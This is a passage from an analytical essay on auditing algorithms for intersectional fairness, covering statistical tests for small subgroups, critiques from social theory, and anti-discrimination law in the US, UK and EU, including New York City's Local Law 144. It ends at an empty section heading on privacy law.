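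The lenient test passes a model if the top of the confidence interval for its accuracy reaches the required level, while the strict test passes it only if the bottom does. A model that gets 800 out of 1,000 decisions right passes both, because its interval runs from 78 to 82 per cent. A model that gets 24 out of 30 right passes only the lenient test. So does one that gets 19 out of 30 right, or 63 per cent, because its interval reaches 78. The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* reasoned much like the lenient test when it declined to infer discrimination from the small number of Black women eligible for promotion. Under the strict approach, the company would have had to show that it had treated them well enough.

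The choice of test determines who bears the risk when data are missing. The pessimist's test suits a police search that can turn an innocent woman into a suspect, but with 2,592 subgroups hardly any system could pass it. An organisation with very little data on a group can easily pass the optimist's test, because it is unlikely to find a violation even if one exists.

Himmelreich and colleagues checked whether, in practice, the optimist's test gives better scores when there is less data on a subgroup. They trained models on 18 public datasets, found the subgroup that determined each score, and removed some of its members. The scores tended to be better when the researchers kept more of the subgroup. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because they measured accuracy partly on people in the models' training data, and accuracy is usually higher for such people.

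If a model is right about both members of a subgroup of two, the formula's accuracy × (1 − accuracy) term is zero, so the interval has no width and the pessimist concludes that the model is perfectly accurate for that subgroup. An exact calculation would put the lower limit at about 22 per cent. Himmelreich and colleagues offer the tests as illustrations, and a better interval would fix this flaw. A minimum standard also permits a good deal of inequality, since a model that was 99 per cent accurate for white men and 76 per cent accurate for Black women could pass either test.

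### Separating real gaps from chance

Ferrara and colleagues built a test that compares a subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's and reports a violation only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the subgroup and the rest of the population each contain at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected, the test uses a standard formula. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation that is more reliable for small counts.

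They also worked out how small a group can be before the test becomes useless. If a model rejects half of all applicants, the test finds a violation in a group of 10 only if at least 9 are rejected. If the model rejects 90 per cent of applicants, the test cannot show that a group of 34 is at a disadvantage, even if every member is rejected. Highly selective employers are therefore the hardest to audit with this test.

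Ferrara and colleagues compared their adaptive test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points, using COMPAS data and census records. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while their test consistently found too little evidence of one. For one large census subgroup, their test detected a gap that the fixed limit missed because it was under 10 points. The adaptive test is clearly better at describing the evidence, but "no significant violation" for a small group may mean only that the group is small, and an employer could easily present it as evidence of fairness.

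*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds this caution into training with a method called SAFER. Suppose a subgroup's gap is 15 points, with an interval from 4 to 26. SAFER mainly penalises the part that chance cannot explain, here about 4 points. If the interval included zero, the penalty would almost disappear.

The paper compares SAFER with six other fairness methods on five datasets. The hardest was a set of census records with 228 subgroups, which averaged 20 people each in the training data. Among settings that at least halved the well-supported gaps, SAFER made the best predictions on every dataset. Its log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.383 on the census records, compared with 0.411 for the next-best method. On German credit records, the two were almost equal, at 0.535 and 0.536. These comparisons favour SAFER somewhat, because they measure fairness by the kind of gap it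 was designed to reduce.

The German data also show that correcting gaps that may be due to chance can make a model useless. Hardly any gap between the subgroups was statistically significant. When the researchers removed SAFER's allowance for chance and set a heavy fairness penalty, the log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving every borrower a 50 per cent chance. But the paper acknowledges that, with the allowance in place, SAFER does little to correct real harm to a small subgroup if the gap is not statistically significant.

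Other recent methods penalise any statistical link between a model's predictions and the whole combination of protected attributes. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, designed a penalty that also works with numeric attributes such as age, without dividing them into bands. On COMPAS data, a penalty based only on whether defendants were white or non-white left gaps between men and women and among the non-white groups. Penalising the full combination of attributes brought the average predictions for all the combinations close together, but made the model somewhat less accurate.

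*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) reports less bias and only modest losses in accuracy on census records and photographs of faces. The program estimates the penalty from one small batch of training data at a time, so each batch should include people from every subgroup, which is difficult when there are thousands. The census test had only eight subgroups, partly because the researchers reduced race to White and Non-White, so a Black woman and an Asian woman could fall into the same one.

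### Borrowing data from related groups

Statisticians can get more from a small subgroup by using data on similar ones. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The simplest version assumes that each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

error rate = baseline + effect of race + effect of sex + effect of age

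With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor then has to estimate 11 numbers instead of 1,024 rates. Every Black person in the data helps estimate the effect of race, and every woman the effect of sex. If the auditor also allows a separate effect for each pair of labels, she has to estimate 56 numbers, which is still manageable.

The simple version assumes that labels do not interact, but an intersectional audit is meant to test whether they do. In the test of Cognitec's police software, adding the gaps for race and sex predicted only about a twentieth of Black women's actual false positive rate. An auditor whose data included too few Black women to measure their rate directly would have relied on this prediction and missed the problem. Adding an effect for each pair of labels would have captured it, but only if the data included enough Black women to estimate that effect.

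Multilevel regression is a compromise. It starts with the prediction from related groups and moves towards the subgroup's own rate as data accumulate:

estimate = w × subgroup's own rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the subgroup. The program works out k from the data, and k is large when most subgroups' error rates are close to the predicted ones. Suppose k is 30, the error rate predicted from related groups is 10 per cent, and the model is wrong about 6 of the 30 people in a subgroup. The subgroup's own error rate is 20 per cent and w is a half, so the estimate is 15 per cent. If the subgroup had 1,000 people and the model were wrong about 200 of them, the prediction would hardly matter and the estimate would be 19.7 per cent.

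This pull towards the prediction prevents many false alarms, because extreme rates in tiny subgroups are usually due to chance. It also understates the harm when a subgroup really is treated unusually badly, especially in the smallest subgroups. An auditor can limit this problem by publishing the raw counts next to the estimates. *MESD* (2026) uses a similar adjustment to check whether the explanations for a system's decisions are equally stable for each subgroup.

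Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky suggest borrowing when training models as well. A model trained on few examples of Black women might learn some statistical patterns from data on Black men. They prefer this to some common ways of filling out small groups, such as generating synthetic faces, which can raise moral objections even if it improves accuracy. But they recommend borrowing only in very specific circumstances. The Cognitec test illustrates the risk, since results for Black men would have been a poor guide to how the software performed on Black women.

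### Which labels to include, and who is behind

With borrowing, an auditor still has to decide how finely to divide people. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky used California census records to examine the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which groups Japanese, Hmong, Cambodian and Indian people together. They found that the best level of detail varied by algorithm and was hard to predict. They advise developers to choose training labels by experiment as well as by knowledge of the groups. For evaluation, they recommend using every group identified in the data, even if the model was trained on broader ones.

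The same advice applies to "Other". If a form offers male, female and other, "other" may combine nonbinary people, intersex people and people with various other identities, who may have little in common. The average for this group can easily hide as much variation as the average for all women.

They also criticise how researchers usually summarise results for many groups. A common measure is the largest difference between any two groups, for example in the true positive rate, the share of deserving people who get the favourable outcome. Suppose the rates are 90 per cent for white men, 85 for white women, 80 for Black men and 70 for Black women. The largest difference is 20 points. It would still be 20 points if white men and Black women swapped rates, or if the rates for both middle groups fell to 71. Hanna and colleagues had made the same objection to statistical parity.

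Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky ranked the groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the original data, and again by the model's true positive rates. The two rankings were highly correlated, even for models trained with fairness constraints. These models could reduce the largest gap between groups and still leave the groups in much the same order. If an auditor publishes the ranking alongside the gap, readers can see whether the groups at the bottom were also at the bottom in the original data.

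## What finer labels still leave out

An auditor who tests every combination of labels still treats each label as a fact about a person that stays the same from one decision to the next. Many social theorists instead see identity as relational, because it consists partly in how other people and institutions treat a person, and contextual, because the same trait can matter a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. If they are right, an auditor could split people into thousands of subgroups and still describe them badly.

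### Relational and contextual identity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use earlobes to explain the relational part in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes, which join directly to the side of the head, because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but the trait has no wider meaning in society, and nobody would think of auditing for it. Then suppose that parents and teachers everywhere steer children with attached earlobes towards the humanities, so few of them apply to study mathematics. A dataset would record the same earlobe shape in both cases, even though belonging to the group now includes being treated as unsuited to mathematics.

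American wage data provide evidence for the contextual part. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, compared 1989 wage gaps across hundreds of cities and picked out four with different patterns. The table gives the gap between men's and women's wages relative to the US urban average.

| City | All workers | Workers with a college education | Workers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
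| Dallas | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Detroit | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Miami | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| St. Louis | Larger | Larger | Larger |

Suppose Nadia had been a graduate working in 1989 and had moved from Detroit to Dallas. Her labels would have stayed the same, but the pay gap between her and male graduates would probably have widened. For a woman without a degree, the gap would probably have narrowed. McCall attributes this difference to the local economies. Detroit was a heavily unionised industrial city that had recently lost factories, while Dallas had shifted to other kinds of work. She suggests that affirmative action would suit regions like Detroit, and that a campaign for a higher minimum wage might do more in regions like Dallas.

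The wage figures support the claim that identity is contextual, but McCall found the pattern by sorting workers in every city with the same few labels. If she had changed the categories from city to city, she could not have compared the cities. She describes three attitudes that feminist researchers take to categories. Some reject them as fictions that help to produce inequality. Others study one neglected group in depth and are wary of generalising about it. McCall recommends a third approach, which is to use existing categories provisionally, despite their flaws, to measure the inequality between groups. Researchers can then test whether a finer group fares differently from a broad one, and sometimes the broad group will be good enough.

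Crenshaw took a similar view. In a passage McCall quotes, she wrote that recognising where categories intersect seemed "more fruitful than challenging the possibility of talking about categories at all".

Labels may also misrepresent how people see themselves. In *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"*, Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024) draw on the psychological theory of social identity, which holds that a person's sense of self comes from the many groups they belong to. Some of these groups, such as a profession or a sports club, appear on no list of protected attributes. Decker et al. add that a social category becomes a collective identity only if the person acknowledges it.

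This matters much less for a study of discrimination than for a study of how people live and think, because people who discriminate often act on the identity they ascribe to someone, which a label can record. The relational view helps defend such labels, because if identity consists partly in how others treat a person, a record of how others classify her captures part of her identity.

It records only how one observer classifies Nadia, and a letting agent and a police officer may classify her differently. The objection therefore holds against a single race column used for every audit, but has little force against a label that records how the people making the audited decision saw her.

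### Attributes and oppression

Kong objects that fairness tests study attributes rather than oppression, and she supports this with Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence. Services designed around white middle-class women did little for many women of colour, for whom poverty, childcare, racist employers and a lack of help in their own language made it hard to leave a violent partner. A shelter that divided its clients by race, income, immigration status and English proficiency might discover that poor immigrant women rarely came, but its staff could not learn from the count that they needed an interpreter.

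Kong applies the same reasoning to face software. It often fails on Black women because developers train it on too few pictures of them, and a subgroup test encourages developers to stop at that explanation. She asks why the pictures were missing. The workers who gather images may think of white or male faces as typical human faces. They are also badly paid and risk losing the work if they question their instructions. The engineers who receive the images are mostly white men, who may not notice a gap. A company could buy more photographs of Black women and equalise its error rates without changing the workers' assumptions, their conditions or the makeup of its engineering team.

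Kong presents this account as likely but does not measure how much each cause contributes. She is still right that an error rate does not explain why the errors happen. The test of Cognitec's police software showed how often it wrongly matched Black women, but not why. However, a woman whose custody photograph is in the database benefits from fewer false matches whatever their cause, and without the subgroup figures nobody would have known there was anything to explain.

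Improving accuracy also doesn't address what the software is used for. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, makes this criticism of *Gender Shades*, whose stated aim was better representation of different faces in datasets and tests. More representative data would not settle whether the police or an employer should use face recognition. Hoffmann acknowledges that Buolamwini and Gebru have both raised that question elsewhere.

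In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how often fairness researchers discuss these wider causes. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", gathered 75 relevant papers and kept 30 that had appeared in AI journals, conferences and books. They took six themes from the work of Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, two leading theorists of intersectionality, and wrote three or four questions about each, such as whether the paper mentions power. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

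| Theme | Papers that engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as considering several identities at once | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality, or how groups, institutions and technologies shape one another | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The lower figures are striking because the test was easy to pass. When Ovalle and colleagues counted only papers that answered three or more questions, the share of papers addressing relationality fell from 60 to 7 per cent. About a fifth of the papers that used the word "intersectionality" cited none of the literature on it. One team combined its ethnicity and marital status columns into a variable called "EthnicMarital" and presented this as its treatment of intersectional fairness.

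The sample is small and depends on what one search engine returned. Three people rated 11 of the papers, but some of the other 19 may have had only one rater. Ovalle and colleagues also report that no engineering paper engaged with inequality, which cannot be right as stated, because they class 11 of the 30 papers as engineering and say that 83 per cent of all the papers engaged with it. The finding may apply only to papers that were purely engineering.

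A paper's error rates can be correct even if it never discusses power, and Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness. They found that most researchers who find a gap between subgroups treat it as a fault in the data or the model and try to remove it there. Papers that described bias as purely statistical were much less likely to discuss relationality or social context than papers that described it as systemic.

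Mirsch and colleagues renewed the criticism in 2025. They value subgroup methods for making some harms visible, but argue that reducing intersectionality to these methods takes the discussion back to 1989. That is too harsh, because the judge in *DeGraffenreid* refused to consider Black women as a group at all, and an auditor who calculates their selection rate has at least done what the plaintiffs asked of the judge. The criticism does hold in a narrower form, since an auditor who finds a difference in outcomes still needs other evidence to say what produced it.

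### When to stop dividing people

Any subgroup test needs a list of attributes, and Kong argues that there is no good way to end the list. She imagines a company that trains hiring software on 25 years of its own records. The software predicts which applicants will succeed, defined as staying at least four years and earning at least one promotion. Most successful employees have been white men. The company hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many left. The software therefore learns to favor white men. A fairness researcher would correct it by giving applicants of every combination of race and gender about the same chance of a job.

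But the records also contain two groups of Asian men. Those with work visas and East Coast degrees mostly succeeded, while American citizens with West Coast degrees mostly did not, so the software marks down the second group too. If the company protects them as well, it will have to consider age, disability, first language and many other attributes, until each group contains one person. At that point the company is promising equal chances to individuals and no longer testing for racism or sexism.

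If the company stops earlier, Kong says its choice is arbitrary. Kearns and colleagues complained that auditors who check race and gender only separately have picked a few groups and ignored the rest. The same complaint applies to auditors who check race and gender together but not class or disability.

Researchers often stop dividing groups when they become too small to measure. Kong objects that discrimination may be the reason a group is small. Other researchers have suggested using only legally protected attributes. This would limit the list, but the law was slow to recognise sexual orientation and gender identity, and an auditor who followed it would have missed the people it did not yet protect. Auditors also cannot calculate a rate for a value that nobody recorded, as with nonbinary passengers at the airport scanner.

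The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants data alone to determine the groups. It is less serious for an auditor who can justify her choice of groups, and the earlobe example suggests how she could. People throughout American society treat Asian women differently because they are Asian women, so a gap in their promotions is unlikely to be an accident. A West Coast degree is more like an attached earlobe. Kong herself raises the possibility that the second group of men did badly by coincidence, and the company can use her emphasis on oppression to decide whether they did.

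Visa status is a harder case. A man whose right to stay in the country depends on his job may remain for four years because he cannot easily leave, and under the company's definition of success, this counts in his favor. Testing the subgroup would reveal its high success rate, but only someone who knows how work visas operate would see that the rate might reflect how hard it is for these workers to leave. An auditor can use such knowledge to defend her list of attributes, but people will disagree about it, and she should expect to revise the list.

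The example also shows a limit of equal hiring rates that a longer list of labels would not fix. If the company hires more Asian women but still refuses to promote them, they will keep leaving.

### When equal rates are not fair

Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and its software admits 10 of the men and 1 of the women. That is a third of each group, so statistical parity holds exactly. Kong, who invented the example, doubts the result is fair. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1 per cent of philosophy doctorate holders in the United States, compared with 8.8 per cent of doctorate holders in all subjects. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate. Kong attributes these low numbers partly to a lack of mentors and to departments that do not take topics such as Black feminist thought seriously.

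Equal admission rates would carry this imbalance into the next generation of philosophers. Kong therefore thinks the programme may need to admit two or all three of the Black women, although either decision would fail a parity test.

An opponent could object that if the programme gives three of its 11 places for these applicants to Black women, the white men's admission rate drops from 33 to 27 per cent, and that the two men who lose their places did not create the obstacles. Kong answers that white men have had the advantage of never meeting those obstacles. That is a reason to give some preference, but it does not determine how much, and she offers no rule for deciding.

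Her own remedy would also have a limited effect. Even if all three Black women got in alongside ten white men, white men would outnumber them by more than three to one. Most of the imbalance comes from who applies, and an admission rate covers only people who apply. The argument that parity is not enough for fairness therefore still holds, and it is stronger than her case for any particular admission rate. That argument also depends on labels, since without them nobody could know how few Black women had earned a doctorate or give their applications extra weight.

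Hoffmann finds a related gap in tests of error rates. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 100 out of 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, so the error rates are equal. In the richer group, 80 of the 100 have the time and money to contest the decision and win. In the poorer group, only 20 do. After the appeals, 2 per cent of creditworthy applicants in the richer group are still wrongly rejected, compared with 8 per cent in the poorer group. An auditor could detect this by counting again after the appeals, so the example supports measuring more of what happens to people rather than abandoning measurement.

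Her deeper criticism is that the field focuses on disadvantage. Fairness researchers ask why some groups do badly but seldom ask how others came to do well. They follow American courts, which, as Crenshaw observed, noticed race and sex mainly when these harmed someone. The usual measures encourage this focus. The impact ratio, for example, makes the most favoured group the standard for everybody else.

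Suppose hiring software gives extra points for an unbroken career, and more men than women have one. An auditor would report that women's selection rate was too low, and the employer might raise women's scores to close the gap. Nobody would have to ask why the employer valued an unbroken career. Hoffmann worries that people will then see women as needing special help, even though the employer had built its idea of a good worker around men.

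However, a comparison of two rates shows one group's advantage as much as the other's disadvantage. The résumé study that Brookings described showed both when it found that white names usually did better. Hoffmann's point therefore mostly concerns the questions researchers ask about their results. She is less fair to Kearns and colleagues when she contrasts intersectionality with "randomly combining infinite variables to see what 'disadvantages' fall out", because their test allows only groups that the auditor has defined beforehand.

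Some harms involve no decision about a person. Kong and Hoffmann both cite the scholar Safiya Noble, who found that a Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornography. A search for unprofessional hairstyles for work brought up pictures of Black women, while a search for professional ones brought up white women. An auditor could count the pictures, but the searches did not decide who got a loan or a job, so tests of selection and error rates do not cover this kind of harm, however finely the auditor divides the groups.

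### Changing only a person's sex

Many experiments on hiring software change a candidate's name and keep everything else the same. The idea behind them is that discrimination means treating someone differently because of her sex or race alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that "sex alone" may not refer to anything.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but within each department women did about as well as men, and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, represents the case with two equations:

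department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Sex affects admission indirectly, through the choice of department, and perhaps also directly, if admissions staff favour men. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by imagining that everyone applies to the same department, say history, and then changing only the sex on the application form. Any resulting difference in admissions is the direct effect, which Pearl takes to be intentional discrimination.

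This reasoning assumes that the two equations describe separate mechanisms, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. This assumption is called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test it on religion. Suppose a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, and a researcher changes the diagram so that all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead. Under modularity, "Catholic" must keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so the change would alter the supposed cause as well as the effect.

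They call this a constitutive relation, not a causal one. A thrown stone causes a window to break, and the throw comes before the break. A water molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, so the atoms do not cause it in this way.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex, as a social status, resembles Catholicism. Part of what it means to be a woman in a society like ours is that people associate mathematics with men and steer girls towards other subjects. A researcher who imagines women and men choosing departments the same way, with everything else about sex unchanged, has removed some of what made sex matter. The same objection applies to Ceragioli and Primiero's method for checking loan decisions, because it requires an auditor to separate gender from its effects on income and other facts about an applicant.

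One weakness of the argument is that it gives no method for deciding which facts are constitutive. If two researchers disagreed about whether a woman's choice of department was part of her status or an effect of it, they would have no way to settle it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hope that diagrams of constitutive relations would at least make such disagreements explicit.

The argument also applies much better to whole societies than to single applications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to tell a decision-maker that one candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and then see what happens. Similarly, a researcher can send GPT-3.5 two résumés that differ only in the name and compare the scores. This experiment is coherent because it changes only a piece of text, and an employer who learns that a name lowers a candidate's score has good reason to stop using the model.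 But it would be a mistake to call the result the effect of race or sex on its own, since the names affect the model only because of what people have associated with them.

Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, are more optimistic about causal diagrams. Social scientists had complained that they could not derive testable predictions from writing on intersectionality. Bright and colleagues replied that some of the theory's characteristic claims are about the causal effects of belonging to intersecting categories, and that researchers can represent these claims in diagrams and test them against evidence.

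The experiment by An and colleagues is one such test. If the effects of race and gender on GPT-3.5's scores added up, Black women would have scored 0.080 points lower than white men, but they scored higher. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names caused the difference. The claim can also fail such a test, as it did when Wang, Shen and Thaler found no significant extra effect from combining labels in their hiring experiment.

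These tests avoid most of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection because the cause is something the decision-maker sees, such as a name, which a researcher can change without changing anyone's life. The objection is much harder to answer when the label stands for a person's whole life. An auditor can compare how often CheXzero, the program that read chest X-rays, missed disease in Black women and in white men. But the auditor cannot easily say what a Black woman's X-ray would look like if her race alone were different, because her work, housing and access to doctors may all have affected her lungs. Which of these the auditor holds constant depends partly on which ones the auditor considers part of the injustice.

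That choice also affects what the Berkeley figures mean. The similar admission rates within departments are good evidence that admissions staff did not generally favour men. But neither those rates nor more labels in the table can show whether it was fair that women had ended up applying to the departments that were hardest to get into.

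## What the law requires auditors to count

An employer that audits its hiring software usually wants to know whether it could lose a lawsuit, so its auditor tends to make the comparisons a court would accept. In *DeGraffenreid*, the judge refused to treat Black women as a separate group for comparison. Other American courts soon disagreed.

### Combined claims in American courts

Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a non-profit agency in Texas from 1967 to 1974 and applied several times for promotion. Every post went to a man or a non-Black woman. In April 1974 the agency advertised two jobs that a white woman and a Black man had held. On the day she applied, Jefferies saw a form showing that another Black man already had one of them on an acting basis. She copied the form and sent it to a board member, and the agency fired her.

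The trial judge rejected her race claim because the man who got the job was Black, and her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts. The judge made no finding on whether the agency had discriminated against her as a Black woman.

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that the trial court should have considered a Black woman's claim of discrimination based on race and sex together. Title VII forbids discrimination by "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the appeals court read "or" as covering any or all of these. It also noted that the House of Representatives had refused to insert "solely" before "sex". The court relied too on "sex plus" cases, in which employers had treated women worse if they had a second characteristic. The Supreme Court had already ruled that a company could not refuse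 to hire mothers of young children while hiring fathers. The Fifth Circuit thought it would be illogical to protect women with children but not Black women, since Title VII lists race but not parenthood.

After the ruling, an employer accused of discriminating against Black women could no longer defend itself by showing that it treated Black men and white women well. The employer that selected 417 of 1,000 applicants could not answer such a claim with its good impact ratios for sex and for race. Jefferies had not yet won, because the court upheld the rejection of her separate race claim and sent the combined claim back for new findings.

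The Tenth Circuit followed this reading of Title VII in *Hicks v. Gates Rubber* (1987). But in *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., used the "sex plus" argument to limit combined claims. It allowed a claimant to add only one protected attribute to sex, because it shared the old worry about endless subgroups.

A similar case reached the Ninth Circuit in the 1990s. Maivan Clech Lam, a professor of Vietnamese descent, had twice applied for a job at the University of Hawai'i's law school. *Lam’s Legacy* recounts that the trial court noted the university had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman, and concluded that the head of the appointments committee could not have discriminated against Asian women. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), the Ninth Circuit reversed that conclusion, holding that race and sex were inseparable in her claim. The ruling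 was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it upheld the dismissal of her claims about one of the two searches, as *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1998), a second appeal, records.

A 2024 California law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1137* (2024), adds "any combination" of protected characteristics to the state's rules on employment, housing, schools and businesses. The rules also cover characteristics a person is only perceived to have, so they protect ascribed identity. If a letting agent turned Nadia away because he took her for an Arab woman, she could rely on that combination regardless of what she had ticked on a form.

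California's SB 1137 was the first state law of its kind, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California is the first state to adopt intersectionality of protected characteristics*. Its practical effect is limited because the legislature declared that it was only stating existing law, and the National Law Review reports that it expressly affirmed *Lam*. SB 1137 makes it harder for a judge to dismiss a claim based on a combination of protected characteristics, but it does not require any employer to calculate a rate for Black women.

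### Britain's unused section 14

Britain enacted a similar provision in 2010 but has not brought it into force. Section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* would forbid direct discrimination because of a combination of two protected characteristics, and a claimant would not have to prove discrimination on each one separately. She could choose the two from age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Nadia, a Black woman with multiple sclerosis, would have to leave out her race, sex or disability.

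A claim under section 14 also requires that the employer treated the claimant worse than someone who shares neither characteristic, which for a Black woman generally means a white man. Suppose an employer uses the gerrymandered classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It rejects both Black women and white men, so on a literal reading a Black woman would have no claim under section 14. She might do better with an ordinary sex discrimination claim, comparing herself with a Black man.

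Even a better comparison would leave out much of the harm that software does, because section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers only direct discrimination. That means worse treatment because of the characteristics themselves. A program that marks down applicants for gaps in employment applies the same rule to everyone, so a claim against it would normally be for indirect discrimination. Section 19, which defines indirect discrimination, refers to one characteristic at a time, and the Act has no equivalent of section 14 for such claims.

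None of this has mattered in practice, because no government has brought section 14 into force. In April 2025 the Labour government still intended to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Call for evidence on equality law changes* (2025). Labour's manifesto had promised stronger protection against dual discrimination, but ministers had not introduced the promised bill by May 2026, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026). The outcome of the consultation, published on 29 October 2026 in the UK government's *Equality law call for evidence*, commits ministers to starting a separate duty on socio-economic inequality, but on combined discrimination it offers only guidance about how the law already protects people.

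### Equal pay in the European Union

The EU's pay transparency law, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), recognises intersectional discrimination. Its preamble names disabled women, Roma women, and young or elderly women among those who may face it. Courts may consider the combination of grounds when they decide whether discrimination happened, whom to compare the worker with, and how much compensation or punishment is appropriate. As Mondaq notes, a worker's compensation must include any damage from intersectional discrimination.

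The directive covers a combination of protected attributes only if sex is one of them. A Roma woman can therefore bring a combined claim, but a Roma man cannot use the directive to complain that his employer pays Roma men less. The preamble also says that employers should not have to collect data on any protected attribute except sex, so an employer's pay report will not help a Roma woman discover that she has a combined claim.

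Suppose 100 men and 100 women do the same work. The men and 80 of the women earn €30 an hour, while the other 20 women, all Roma, earn €24. The women's average is €28.80, 4 per cent below the men's. Under the directive, an unexplained gap of at least 5 per cent can oblige an employer to review its pay with workers' representatives. This employer would stay below that threshold while paying Roma women 20 per cent less than everyone else.

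The EU does not require employers to collect data on workers' ethnicity or religion, because many employers do not have it and a duty to ask would create sensitive records in every large company. A worker who suspects pay discrimination can still use other evidence, such as outside statistics, and a court can compare her with a hypothetical man if no real man does similar work. According to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it.

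Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so by September. Workers in the other 22 countries did not yet have all of the directive's protections.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers to count combinations of demographic groups. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary of the results. Under the city's rules, the audit must include impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

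For the employer with 1,000 applicants, the combined part of the audit would look like this if software had made the selection:

| Applicants | Applied | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 200 | 48% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 45% | 0.94 |
| White men | 400 | 40% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 100 | 26% | 0.54 |

The employer passed the four-fifths rule on race and sex separately, but it must now publish the intersectional impact ratio of 0.54. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer with a low ratio to keep using the software unchanged. A rejected applicant could still use the figure in a discrimination suit.

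When a tool gives a score instead of a decision, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 white men and 100 Black women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all white men and the employer interviews only those 20, no Black woman gets an interview.

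The race categories come from a federal employment form that lists seven racial and ethnic groups, or 14 combinations when each is divided by two sexes. The form puts everyone of more than one race into a single group, so the group's average could easily hide a low rate for women like Nadia.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2 per cent of the people in the data. She must explain why and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can usually work out the ratio themselves. The exception exists because there is too little data on small groups, so a minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. In a pool of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, although a selection rate of 30 per cent for that group would have a standard error of only about a third of a percentage point.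 In a pool of 200, she would have to include a group of four, where one more hire would change the rate by 25 points.

The rules let auditors pool applicants to several employers under some conditions, and this averaging can also hide harm. A tool might treat Black women well at nine companies and badly at the tenth, and all ten could publish the same reassuring ratio. The ratios also exclude applicants who do not state their race or sex. The auditor reports how many there are but may not guess the missing information.

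Besides disability, the audit law leaves out age, religion and sexual orientation. If software rejected nearly every woman over 50, the required tables might show nothing unusual. The city's human rights law forbids discrimination on these grounds, so an employer could comply with the audit law and still violate the human rights law.

### How few employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the software from 13. Employers without reports may still have followed the law. Some may not have used such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell an employer the law does not cover from one that is ignoring it, which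 is why the researchers called the result null compliance.

This also makes the published ratios a biased sample. An employer that sees a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law does not apply. The average published ratio would then look better than the average across all tools.

City officials mostly waited for complaints, although rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's work. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases at the same companies. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, though fines can build up daily. A large employer may well fear the publicity from a bad ratio more than the fine for hiding it.

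### Privacy law and the data an audit needs

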